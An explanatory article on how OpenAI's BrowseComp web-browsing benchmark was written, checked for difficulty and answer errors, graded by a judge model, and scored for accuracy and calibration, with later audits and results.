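# How OpenAI built and scored the original BrowseComp benchmark

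## What BrowseComp tests and how its questions were written

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 short-answer questions that test whether AI systems can find obscure facts on the web. OpenAI released it in April 2025, along with a paper by Jason Wei, Zhiqing Sun and eight colleagues. The name is short for "Browsing Competition", according to Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp* page, which documents a public re-implementation. People wrote all the questions. Each has a reference answer, usually a name, a title or a number, and a response counts as correct when it matches. Finding the answer can mean going through tens or even hundreds of websites, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*.

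BrowseComp tests browsing agents, which are language models that can search the web and read pages over many steps before they answer. A browsing agent uses what it reads to choose its next search, whereas a simpler chatbot with a search tool might run one query and summarise the top results. The strongest agent in the original BrowseComp results was OpenAI's Deep Research, which solved about half the questions. OpenAI had launched it two months earlier, and OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) put its working time at tens of minutes per task. It runs on an early version of the reasoning model o3, which OpenAI optimised for browsing. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that the model learned to search, click and scroll by reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Some of the training tasks had known answers, as BrowseComp questions do, so that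 a second model could mark the attempts automatically.

### Why SimpleQA was no longer enough

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an earlier OpenAI set of 4,326 short factual questions that test what a model knows. The people OpenAI hired to write them, whom it calls trainers, could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI model responses was wrong. The questions were hard for models working from memory. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, answered 38.2% of them correctly.

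SimpleQA was not hard for a model with a search engine. A typical question names its subject (a prize and a year, say), so one query leads almost directly to the right page. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions. In March 2025, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) reported SimpleQA scores of 90% for GPT-4o with search and 88% for GPT-4o mini with search. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, which puts the higher score perhaps seven points below the practical ceiling and leaves very little room to distinguish a good browsing agent from an excellent one.

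OpenAI wanted BrowseComp to measure "persistence and creativity in finding information", and did not present this harder test as representative of everyday use. It compared BrowseComp to programming competitions, which InfoQ quotes it as calling "an incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents". A contest problem has a precise statement and a solution that a machine can check. Much of a programmer's real work has neither, but a high contest ranking is still evidence of real skill.

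BrowseComp's answers are only a few words long, so it cannot test how well an agent writes a longer response, such as a comparison of three pension schemes, which takes several paragraphs and some judgement about what to include. It also cannot test how an agent handles an ambiguous request, where the best response may be to ask the user what they meant, because the trainers had to write questions with a single indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in SimpleQA, leaving open whether a model that gets short facts right will also get the facts right in a long response.

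### Writing a question backwards

BrowseComp's trainers wrote questions by starting from the answer, so these are known as inverted questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the procedure. The trainer picks an object (a person, place or thing), lists its properties, and selects several that together should identify it. The question then asks for the object that has all of them.

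The choice of properties makes this hard to solve. Each property should fit a great many candidates on its own. If $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_k$ are the sets of objects that fit each property, the trainer wants every $S_i$ to be large and the intersection $S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_k$ to contain exactly one object.

OpenAI distributes the real questions only in encrypted form, so this example is invented. A trainer starts from a paper about coral reefs that appeared at a large marine-science conference. The paper's first author has an undergraduate degree in music, and its last author used to be a schoolteacher. The trainer asks for the title of a paper presented at that conference between 2012 and 2017 whose first author studied music and whose last author once taught in a school. The trainer leaves out coral because mentioning it would make the paper too easy to find.

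Suppose 5,000 papers fit the clue about the conference and the years. Checking two authors' backgrounds for each paper would take about 10,000 lookups, or 167 hours at a minute per lookup. If somebody proposes the coral paper, a solver can confirm it with three pages, one for the conference and the year and two for the authors' backgrounds.

A solver doesn't need to do all 10,000 lookups. If one first author in fifty studied music, the solver can rule out 4,900 of the papers with one lookup each, so checking them all takes 5,100 lookups. It would be better still to start from a different clue, for instance by looking for interviews with marine biologists who trained as musicians, if there aren't many. This is presumably the "creativity" in OpenAI's description, and the solver needs persistence if that search finds nothing.

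In some questions, the constraints form a chain, so the solver has to identify one thing to learn what to look for next. An early mistake wastes all the work after it. In a made-up example from Inspect Evals, the solver has to identify a footballer who scored in the 1998 World Cup final, then the actress he married, and then a 1995 film she appeared in.

There was also a rule for the answers, which InfoQ quotes as "single, indisputable, short answers that would not change over time". It closely follows the rules for SimpleQA, and Wei and colleagues explain how those worked in practice. A SimpleQA trainer could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The question had to say "which city" or "which company". Questions about facts that might change had to specify a fixed point in time, such as a particular season of a television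 series. The dates in the coral question serve a similar purpose, because without them every new conference would add papers to the pool, and one of those might fit the question.

Trainers also had to check that existing models and a few quick Google searches did not produce the answer. The general approach has since spread to other languages. Annotators for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, write questions that are hard to answer by direct search but have unique, stable answers that are easy to verify.

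### Topics, length and the canary string

Allabadi and colleagues list entertainment, science, history, politics and geography among the subjects, but do not say how many questions fall under each. A few questions need something other than reading. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), who built *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of the benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, counted 42 that depend on distances from Google Maps.

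BrowseComp's questions are long, averaging 128.86 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly a hundred English words, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in *EvoBrowseComp*. Questions in DeepSearchQA, another English benchmark for search agents, average 65.33. Wang, Wang and colleagues also drew each question as a graph. Each node is an entity, an attribute or a set of either, and the links between nodes are logical operations, such as taking the overlap of two sets or going from a prize to its winners. BrowseComp questions average 8.85 nodes, against 5.83 for DeepSearchQA. The node count is a fair indication of how many linked facts a solver has to keep track of, though it includes the answer and the intermediate steps as well as the clues. Chen and colleagues found a similar number when they had GPT-4o break BrowseComp questions into simpler self-contained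 queries, about seven per question.

The effort of writing these questions is wasted if they and their answers end up in models' training data. Each entry in the BrowseComp file therefore carries a canary string, a distinctive marker that should not appear anywhere else. According to *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of AI benchmarks, developers can search their scraped web data for such a string and remove any text that contains it, and benchmark makers can use it to identify developers who trained on the test.

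BrowseComp also uses the canary to encrypt and decrypt the entry. Anyone can read the questions because the decryption code is public, but the encryption still guards against automatic crawlers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) recommends publishing the key with the data, on the grounds that the main danger is a crawler copying plain text unintentionally. It also warns against printing test examples in research papers, since crawlers collect those too.

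Neither measure helps once somebody has posted a question on a web page without its marker. Wang and colleagues say a 2026 report by the AI company Anthropic confirms that BrowseComp answers have leaked into public data.

### What the writer cannot know

The trainer who wrote the coral question knows that the coral paper fits every clue, because the clues came from that paper. But the trainer doesn't know whether any of the other 4,999 papers also fits, and finding out would require the same search that makes the question difficult. Making an inverted question harder to solve by brute force therefore also makes it harder to show that it has only one answer.

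A rough calculation suggests how easily a question that looks very specific can have more than one right answer. If one first author in fifty studied music and, independently, one last author in fifty used to teach in a school, then one paper in 2,500 fits both clues by chance. About two of the 4,999 other papers should therefore fit, so the question probably has three right answers. Adding a clue that only one paper in a hundred satisfies would cut the expected number of other matches to 0.02.

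That seems to fix it, but trainers do not know these frequencies, and real clues are seldom independent. A laboratory that welcomes career changers may well employ both the former musician and the former teacher, and may have published several papers that list them both. Extra clues can also make a question easier, since each one gives the solver another place to start. *LakeQA* (2026), a later benchmark whose appendix summarises how BrowseComp was made, describes the trainers as adding qualifiers until the chosen fact was the unique solution, but they could only add them until they no longer expected a second solution.

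SimpleQA had a decent safeguard against questions with more than one correct answer. A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. This works when the second trainer can find an answer in reasonable time, but BrowseComp's trainers were aiming for questions that most people could not solve in ten minutes. If a second trainer gave up on a question, that would not show whether it had another correct answer. *CMASS* (2026), a suite of search tasks with its own rules for auditing answers, states more generally that a failed search does not prove that a candidate qualifies or that it doesn't, and that finding no further candidates does not prove that there are none.

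The best measurement of how often inverted questions have more than one valid answer comes from *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp. Ten annotators with postgraduate degrees wrote questions backwards from known answers, with instructions to combine conditions so that only one answer would fit. Zhou and colleagues removed the easy questions, which left 404, and ran several leading AI systems on each. Annotators then checked whether any answer that differed from the intended one also met all the conditions. At least one did for 115 questions (28%), and Zhou and colleagues removed those questions.

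The figure does not apply directly to BrowseComp. The Chinese questions have fewer linked facts, 6.63 nodes on average by Wang and colleagues' count, which makes rival answers more likely. But the check could catch only the rival answers that an AI system proposed, so the true rate among the 404 may have been higher. Still, careful writers with explicit instructions wrote many ambiguous questions without noticing.

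The check cleverly gets around the trainer's problem by using the same asymmetry that makes the questions work. Finding a rival answer from scratch takes a lot of searching, but checking one that a model has already proposed takes only a few lookups. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark built on recent facts, uses the same approach. Several language models generate a pool of candidate answers, and human verifiers test each one against the clues.

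If the trainer missed a second answer that satisfies every clue in a BrowseComp question, an agent that finds it gets no credit, because the language model that marks responses compares them only with the reference answer. Outsiders also struggle to retrace the trainer's steps because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the published data include questions and answers but not the addresses of the supporting pages. Chen and colleagues had to gather the evidence again themselves, and they removed 13 questions whose answers were ambiguous or not unique.

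## How the difficulty and the answers were checked

Before a question went into BrowseComp, its trainer had to show that it was hard by testing it on AI models, a search engine and other people. These three checks did not test whether the reference answer was right, or whether it was the only right answer. Most of the evidence about that comes from researchers who reviewed the questions after OpenAI released them.

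### The three checks

The trainer gave the question to OpenAI's own models, all of which had to fail to answer it correctly. *Benchmarking Browsing Agents*, a summary on the DAIR.AI Academy website, lists the models as GPT-4o with and without browsing, the reasoning model o1, and an earlier version of Deep Research. Running GPT-4o without browsing screened out questions that a model could answer from memory. The early Deep Research was presumably the most likely to find the answer, since OpenAI had built it for long searches.

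Although the questions had passed this check, the released version of Deep Research solved about half of BrowseComp. It was probably a better agent than the one the trainers had used. Chance also plays a part, because an agent that solves a question on one attempt in three will usually fail a single attempt.

For the search-engine check, trainers ran five Google searches and confirmed that the answer wasn't on the first page of results, according to Galileo (2026), a company that sells AI evaluation tools. (*LakeQA* gives the number of searches as up to five.) This rules out questions like SimpleQA's, where one obvious query leads to the right page. But the trainer chose the queries, and five is not many for a question with several clues, each of which a solver could search for in several ways.

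Allabadi and colleagues write that trainers made sure another person could not answer the question within ten minutes. If someone could, the trainer had to add conditions to make it harder, according to *LakeQA*.

BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese counterpart, suggests that testing the questions on people was worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues had annotators search for each answer with three combinations of keywords on each of three search engines (Baidu, Bing and Google). The annotators also tried GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search, and rewrote the question if both models found the answer easily. That left 480 questions. Other annotators then had ten minutes per question, with search engines but no language models, and solved 76 of them, about one in six, despite the earlier checks.

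Ten minutes is a fairly weak test of difficulty. *LiveBrowseComp* had three people try each question and dropped it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

If a trainer stored a wrong answer with a question, the question could pass all three of BrowseComp's checks, because a model or person who found the right answer would appear to have failed. Suppose 5 in every 100 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and the models can solve half of the other 95. The model check then removes 47 or 48 sound questions and probably none of the faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to nearly 10%. *Hard or Mislabeled* (2026) reports this kind of increase in image-recognition benchmarks.

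### How often people could solve the questions

OpenAI also had trainers try to solve questions they had not written. They attempted 1,255 questions and solved 29.2% within two hours, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*. They gave up on the other 70.8%. For the questions they solved, their answers matched the reference answers 86.4% of the time. Online notes on the BrowseComp paper list 367 solved questions and 317 matching answers.

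The questions counted as solved include 50 on which the trainer's answer differed from the reference answer. Trainers matched the reference answer on 317 of the 1,255 questions, or about 25%. That percentage is the better one to compare with a model's accuracy, because a model gets credit only for matching the reference answer.

Some of the 50 mismatches will be the solvers' mistakes, since someone who has been searching for an hour and a half may well accept a candidate that fits most of the clues. Others could come from faulty reference answers, or from questions with a second answer that also fits every clue. It isn't possible to tell from the counts alone how many mismatches each cause explains.

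SimpleQA kept a question only if two trainers' answers agreed. It also required the two trainers' sources to come from at least two different websites, and had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. OpenAI can't have applied the agreement rule to BrowseComp, because it would have removed the 50 questions whose answers didn't match and the 888 with no second answer, leaving only 317.

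Most of the 888 unsolved questions are presumably hard. But a solver can also fail because a clue is mistaken, since they may find the right answer and reject it for not matching the clue. The 70.8% therefore includes an unknown number of questions that went unsolved because of such mistakes.

A repeat of the test in 2026 gave a similar result. *LiveBrowseComp* recruited annotators who had not written any of its questions and had them work on both benchmarks using only web search. The annotators had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the *LiveBrowseComp* ones.

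This agreement is stronger evidence if the annotators tried many questions. With 100 questions, for instance, the margin of error on a 30% solve rate would be about nine percentage points either way. The comparison also depends on what counts as solved. If the 30% includes only answers that matched the reference, the comparable original figure is 25%, not 29%. Either way, people who are used to this kind of question fail to solve most of them, even when they have hours to try.

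### Finding the evidence again

Chen and colleagues did the largest re-examination of the questions as a by-product of building the document collection for BrowseComp-Plus, which needed the pages that support each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its reference answer and asked it to list the clues, each with a web address and a supporting passage. Software then downloaded the pages, and people checked them.

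| Step | Questions lost | Questions left | Main reason for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release | – | 1,266 | – |
| o3 looks for evidence | 124 | 1,142 | o3 declined to answer, or its output had the wrong format |
| Software downloads the pages | 137 | 1,005 | At least one page did not exist or would not download |
| People check the evidence | 175 | 830 | Annotators could not gather enough evidence |

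Chen and colleagues dropped 436 questions, about a third of the total, but this share is not an error rate, because 261 of those questions were removed before any annotator had looked at them. If even one page was missing at the download step, a clue would lack support, so they dropped the whole question. A good question could therefore be lost because o3 had made up an address or because a website blocked the software.

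The human check was more informative and took 14 university students over 400 hours. Students had to mark the passage that justified each clue, then decide whether the evidence as a whole was enough to answer the question. If it wasn't, they had to search for at least 20 more minutes before rejecting the question.

The questions that Chen and colleagues excluded include the 42 that depend on Google Maps distances. These questions are not necessarily flawed. An agent that can use Google Maps could answer them, but a fixed collection of documents is unlikely to contain the distance between two arbitrary places.

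The 13 ambiguous questions are a more serious problem. In one, the agent has to find the username of the person who wrote a particular story on an internet forum. The forum credits three usernames, but the reference answer is only one of them. An agent that returned either of the others would be right about the story but would probably get no credit.

If all 55 of these questions were removed at the last step, about 120 others were also rejected, most of them for lack of evidence. Those rejections cast doubt on the idea that BrowseComp's answers are easy to verify, because the annotators had the answer and o3's list of pages but still could not confirm every clue. Some of the pages may have changed or vanished since the trainers used them, and some may never have supported the clue. Checking also takes more work than in the coral example, which needed three pages. The 830 questions that survived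 have an average of 6.1 supporting documents each.

Chen and colleagues also found questions that were wrong, though they give an example and not a count. The question asks for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor are two different people with the same name. A trainer may have searched for the author's name, found a page about the actor, and added a clue from it. An agent that makes the same mistake will get the question right, while a more careful one may reject the intended book.

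The 830 remaining questions have fewer errors than the original set, but some errors remain. Chen and colleagues sampled ten judgements from each annotator for the group to discuss, and found a little over 80% agreement. Anyone who had made a mistake then had to relabel their earlier questions. Annotators also started from the reference answer and looked for evidence to support it, so they would notice another answer that also fit the question only by accident.

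### Errors in the cleaned set

In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for faulty clues and rival answers in 200 questions drawn at random from the 830. They had developed their method to help an agent choose between its own candidate answers. A model first splits the question into separate statements, with a blank where the answer goes. For the coral question, these would include "[answer] was presented at the conference" and "the first author of [answer] studied music". The model then puts a candidate answer in the blank, searches for evidence, and labels each statement as supported, contradicted or not found. The candidate's score is the fraction of statements labelled as supported.

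This gives two warning signs. If the model proposes the reference answer but that answer scores below 1, the question may contain a mistake. If two different answers both score 1, the question may have more than one right answer. The models' labels are fairly reliable. When Zhao and colleagues reviewed samples by hand, they agreed with 114 of 118 labels from GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 from Gemini 3 Flash. They still counted a flagged question as an error only after two of them had examined it independently and agreed.

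They confirmed ten errors, or 5% of the sample. Four were mistakes in the question:

- One trainer had again merged two people with the same name, the author of an article and the winner of an architecture medal.
- Another had called a rapper's debut album a mixtape.
- A third question has a man leaving school a year after he was admitted, when he left after less than a year.
- The fourth has the wrong founding period for a hospital near a mosque, and a minimum floor area for the mosque that some sources contradict.

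The other six questions have several valid answers, but in three of them the answers are different names for the same person or place, such as the longer and shorter names of a field. The remaining three have distinct answers. An author wrote two books that fit the description, two scientists had papers that matched the same clues, and a player had belonged to several teams before the transfer in question.

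These errors don't all affect an agent's score equally. The four mistaken questions were found because the model had proposed the reference answer anyway, so they were still solvable. Where the answers are variants of a name, the result depends on how strictly the judge compares them. That leaves three questions in 200, or 1.5%, on which an agent could do everything right and return a completely different answer from the reference.

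The audit also helps a little to explain the 50 mismatches in OpenAI's human test. If 3% of the 367 solved questions had more than one valid answer, as in the audit's sample, that could explain at most about 11 of the mismatches. Most of the 50 would then be due to solvers' mistakes or faulty reference answers, and solvers' mistakes seem more likely.

But 5% is probably too low for the original 1,266 questions. With a sample of 200, the rate in the cleaned set could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, and the cleaned set already excluded some of the worst questions. The model was also searching Chen and colleagues' collection of about 100,000 documents, so it had little chance of finding a rival answer whose evidence was elsewhere on the web. A plainly wrong reference answer could also trigger neither warning sign if the model never proposes it and finds just one answer that fits every clue.

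### Looking for rival answers before release

Before publishing BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues used systems including Perplexity, o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for alternative answers to its questions. After this check, they removed 28% of the questions that had passed the ten-minute test, leaving 289 for release.

A rate of 28% is far higher than the 3% in Zhao and colleagues' sample, and chance can't explain the difference. The Chinese questions have fewer conditions, and nobody had cleaned them beforehand. The systems could also search the open web, and their different ways of searching probably led them to a wider range of answers. The rate for the original BrowseComp is probably between the two, and closer to 3% because its questions are much more specific.

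OpenAI's trainers could have done something similar. When GPT-4o, o1 or the early Deep Research gave an answer that differed from the reference answer, that answer might also have been correct. A trainer who only checked whether the two matched would conclude that the question was hard and might miss that it was ambiguous.

Zhou and colleagues discarded their ambiguous questions. Zhao and colleagues instead reworded the four mistaken questions and added the other valid answers to the remaining six. They made these repairs only in their own 200-question subset, so an agent that takes the original test can still lose credit for a correct answer.

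## How answers are graded and confidence is measured

BrowseComp scores only an agent's final response, which contains an explanation, an exact answer, and a confidence from 0% to 100% that the answer is right. A second language model, the judge, checks whether the answer matches the trainer's reference answer. The agent's accuracy is the share of its answers that match. A separate measure, calibration error, compares the agent's confidence with how often it is right.

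### From response to verdict

According to Ryan Lee's online notes on the BrowseComp paper (2025), OpenAI adapted the judge's instructions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert-level academic questions. Chen and colleagues print the version they used for BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. Neither Lee nor Weights & Biases names the model OpenAI used as the judge.

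The judge receives the question, the agent's whole response and the reference answer. It then does four things:

1. It copies the final answer out of the response, or writes "None" if there isn't one.
2. It explains whether that answer differs from the reference answer in any way that matters.
3. It returns "yes" if the two match and "no" if they don't. Any inconsistency or ambiguity means a "no".
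4. It copies out the agent's confidence, or puts 100 if the response has none.

The judge must not try to solve the question or argue for a different answer. Without this rule, a judge model that could never have answered such a hard question might overrule a trainer who knew the answer.

The judge can accept a correct answer that is written differently from the reference answer, while a simple program that checks for identical strings of characters would mark it wrong. For example, if the reference answer is "4 March 1987" and the agent returns "March 4th, 1987", the judge should return "yes" because both are the same day. If the agent returns "04/03/1987", the judge should return "no", because an American reader would take that to mean 3 April. Differences like these are common. When Chen and colleagues gathered evidence for the questions, they found many pages that gave the answer in another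 date format or in different words, and an agent may well copy what it reads.

A looser program could accept any response that contains the reference answer, but this would reward hedging. If the reference answer is "Karin Lindqvist" and the agent's exact answer is "Anna Lindqvist or Karin Lindqvist", the looser program would accept it. The judge should give no credit, either because it finds no single final answer and writes "None", or because it copies both names and rejects them as ambiguous. An agent that can't decide between the two does better to pick one and report 50% confidence. It can still discuss both in its explanation.

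The judge also accepts a numerical answer "within a small margin of error", though the prompt doesn't specify how small. The allowance makes sense for *Humanity's Last Exam*, where many answers come from calculations and two correct solvers may round differently, and for the BrowseComp questions that depend on Google Maps distances. But if a question asks for a year and the answer is 1987, 1986 is wrong even though it is within 0.1%. The judge therefore has to infer from the question whether a close answer is good enough.

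### What the judge cannot detect

The judge cannot detect a wrong reference answer. OpenAI removed 21 questions with ambiguous or incorrect reference answers, according to Weights & Biases, but later audits found more.

A lucky guess gets full credit. If a question asks how many papers a researcher published and the agent can't find a list, it might guess seven, and if seven is correct, the judge can't distinguish the guess from a careful count. The explanation doesn't affect the grade, so an agent still gets credit if it draws the right answer from an irrelevant page or invents its reasons afterwards.

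Chen and colleagues measured the quality of evidence separately, by having agents cite the documents they relied on. With the better of the two main search tools they tested, GPT-5 was more accurate than o3, at 70% against 63%. But human annotators had labelled as evidence an average of 92% of the documents o3 cited for a question, compared with 83% for GPT-5 and 59% for Claude Opus 4. These figures may slightly understate the quality of the citations, because an unlabelled document might still be relevant.

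A judge can also make mistakes. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a paper on how reasoning models report confidence, describes a human audit of 200 items from a different automatic grading system. In one case, the response gave an answer but the software extracted nothing. In another, the grader accepted the wrong World Cup stadium because it treated two South African stadiums as the same one.

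Zhao and colleagues checked their own judge, GPT-5.4-mini, by reviewing 200 randomly chosen examples by hand, and disagreed with one of its grades. That is an error rate of 0.5%, but with so small a sample the true rate could be nearly 3%, or about 35 questions in a set the size of BrowseComp.

This is reassuring about automatic judges in general, but it does not validate OpenAI's original judge. Zhao and colleagues used a later model and tested on three other benchmarks as well as BrowseComp-Plus. They also gave their judge the agent's answer directly, whereas BrowseComp's judge must first extract it from the response.

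### How calibration error works

*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that reports 70% confidence on a set of questions and gets about 70% of them right. A single question can't show calibration, because the answer is either right or wrong. The calculation therefore groups answers with similar confidences into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers.

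Phan and colleagues use the root-mean-square form of calibration error. They do not print the formula, but they take their code from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper about image classifiers. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper that Hendrycks also led, gives the version for a finite set of answers. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-science proofs that follows *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives the same one:

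$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right)^2}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$.

Suppose an agent answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 90% confidence, and half of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 30% confidence, and 20% of those are right. If each group is one bin, the gaps are 40 and 10 percentage points, and the error is

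$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.1^2} = \sqrt{0.096 + 0.004} \approx 31.6\%$$

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. The more confident group has 60% of the answers but contributes 96% of the sum. Without squaring, the average gap would be 28%.

Real confidences are more spread out than those in the two-bin example, so someone has to choose the bin boundaries. Hendrycks and colleagues use adaptive binning, which sorts the answers by confidence and divides the list into groups of equal size. *AugMix* puts 100 answers in each bin, while *TCSAlgBench* uses a setting of 40.

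Bin size can greatly affect the measured error. With bins of 100, all the answers in the example would fall into one bin, with an average confidence of 66% and an accuracy of 38%, so the error would be 28%. If 80% of the less confident answers were right instead of 20%, two bins would give an error of 44%, but one bin would give only 4%. This is because the agent's overconfidence on some questions would cancel its underconfidence on others. BrowseComp has enough questions for about a dozen bins of 100, so cancellation on this scale is unlikely.

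Later papers give different accounts of which formula BrowseComp used. *K-BrowseComp* reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring, over five confidence ranges of equal width, and describes this as following BrowseComp. *BrowseComp-Plus* also follows BrowseComp but calculates the error as *Humanity's Last Exam* does, so the two papers' calibration figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI probably used the *Humanity's Last Exam* method, since it took its judge prompt from there.

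Counting a missing confidence as 100% can also sharply raise the calibration error. Suppose an agent answers 80 questions at 50% confidence and gets 40 right, which is perfect calibration. On another 20 questions it runs out of time and returns neither an answer nor a confidence, so the judge records 20 wrong answers at 100% confidence. If those 20 form their own bin, the error rises from zero to $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 45%, although the agent never overstated its confidence.

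Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the calibration error blank for Search-R1, a model whose fixed output format has no place for a confidence score. Search-R1 got about 10% of the questions right with the better search tool, so the default confidence of 100% would have given it a calibration error of about 90%.

Even without missing values, a low calibration error doesn't mean an agent is accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model could get every answer wrong, report 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. A model that was always right but reported 0% confidence would have the worst possible error, 100%.

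A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidences don't help a user decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% on every answer has an error of zero, but its confidences don't separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), does reflect how well they are separated. It would be 0.25 for this model and 0 for one that reported 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones.

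### How well calibrated the models were

OpenAI included calibration in its BrowseComp results, but independent accounts give few numbers. Ryan Lee mentions a calibration error of 91% without naming the model, and asks whether 100% is the maximum. It is for the root-mean-square formula, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed 100 percentage points.

Lee and Weights & Biases both say that models with browsing were poorly calibrated and often gave wrong answers with too much confidence. Weights & Biases says that Deep Research in particular sometimes treats sources as more reliable than they are.

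The 91% calibration error is hard to attribute to Deep Research, because the agent's accuracy was 51.5%. An error of 91% requires the sum under the square root to be about 0.828. Even if Deep Research was completely sure of every wrong answer, those answers would add only 0.485. The right answers would have to add the rest, which is possible only if their average confidence was about a third or less.

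Deep Research would then have been far less confident when it was right than when it was wrong. Yet Weights & Biases reports that choosing the best of several attempts raised Deep Research's accuracy, and takes this as a sign that the model's confidence often indicates which answers are right. So either the 91% describes a model that was nearly always wrong, such as GPT-4o with browsing, or OpenAI's calculation differed from the formula above.

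High calibration errors are common on very hard question sets. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that most models had errors above 70% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. In BrowseComp, some of the error probably comes from the way trainers chose the questions. Even if GPT-4o were well calibrated on ordinary questions, so that 70% of the answers it gave at 70% confidence were right, it would look badly overconfident on BrowseComp. The trainers kept only questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy on them will be close to zero whatever confidence it reports. The effect should be weaker for later models, because the trainers did not choose questions that those models had got wrong.

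Zhou and colleagues found some support for the idea that browsing makes calibration worse. On BrowseComp-ZH, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a calibration error of 59% when it answered directly and 65% with search on. They consider this consistent with OpenAI's findings, though it is a small difference in one model.

The fullest set of calibration results comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus in 2025. OpenAI's agents searched the web, but these used a retriever (software that selects documents in response to a query) to search the benchmark's fixed document collection. The two main retrievers were BM25, which matches the words in the query, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which uses a neural network to match its meaning.

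| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Calibration error with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Calibration error with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 68.96% | 35.42% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 51.58% | 28.67% | 44.08% |
| gpt-oss-120B (high effort) | 28.67% | 46.48% | 42.89% | 40.34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 22.00% | 36.14% | 12.79% |
| o3 | 49.28% | 12.58% | 63.49% | 16.77% |
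| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 13.50% | 70.12% | 9.11% |

Calibration errors range from 68.96% for GPT-4.1 with BM25 to 9.11% for GPT-5 with the Qwen3 retriever. More accurate models tend to have lower errors, but accuracy explains only part of the difference. With BM25, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 both got about 15% of the questions right, yet GPT-4.1's calibration error was three times as high. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its calibration error, so Opus 4, though often wrong, had an average confidence of at most about 38%. GPT-4.1 must have reported high confidence in many of its wrong answers, unless it often left the confidence out and the judge filled in 100.

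Switching from BM25 to the Qwen3 retriever raised the accuracy of all nine models that reported confidences, and lowered the calibration error of all but two, o3 and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B. This is consistent with the finding that browsing hurts calibration, because Chen and colleagues were comparing better search with worse search rather than measuring the effect of adding search.

They also tested OpenAI's two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and concluded that calibration error tends to fall as a model reasons for longer. This held for the smaller model, whose error with the Qwen3 retriever fell from 36% at low effort to 28% at high effort. With the same retriever, the larger model's error fell only from 41% to 40%, and with BM25 it rose from 44% to 46%, even though its accuracy tripled.

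## What the scores showed at release and since

When OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing got 1.9% of the 1,266 questions right, and Deep Research got 51.5%. OpenAI also tested GPT-4.5 and o1, but later results tables tend to leave them out. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a collection of published results, lists the same score for Deep Research, along with 49.7% for o3 and 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI system. By the summer of 2026, the best systems were scoring above 90%.

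### Search tools and persistence

GPT-4o had scored 90% on SimpleQA with a search engine, so it could use one. It scored only 1.9% on BrowseComp, where the first query seldom leads to the right page. The drop suggests that a search tool adds very little on these questions unless the model keeps searching and changes its approach when a search fails.

It's hard to say how much of Deep Research's lead came from persistence, because it also had a stronger reasoning model and had been trained on browsing tasks with known answers, which is roughly BrowseComp's format. If some of those tasks were inverted questions, part of its 51.5% score reflects practice at this kind of puzzle and may not carry over to ordinary research requests.

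Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with BrowseComp-Plus, because every model searched the same documents with the same tool. With the word-matching retriever BM25, GPT-4.1 made about 10 searches per question and o3 made about 26. GPT-4.1's searches found 16% of the documents that human annotators had labelled as evidence, and o3's found 57%. GPT-4.1 answered 15% of the questions correctly, and o3 answered 49%. o3 searched about two and a half times as often but found more than three times as much of the evidence, which suggests that its queries were also better.

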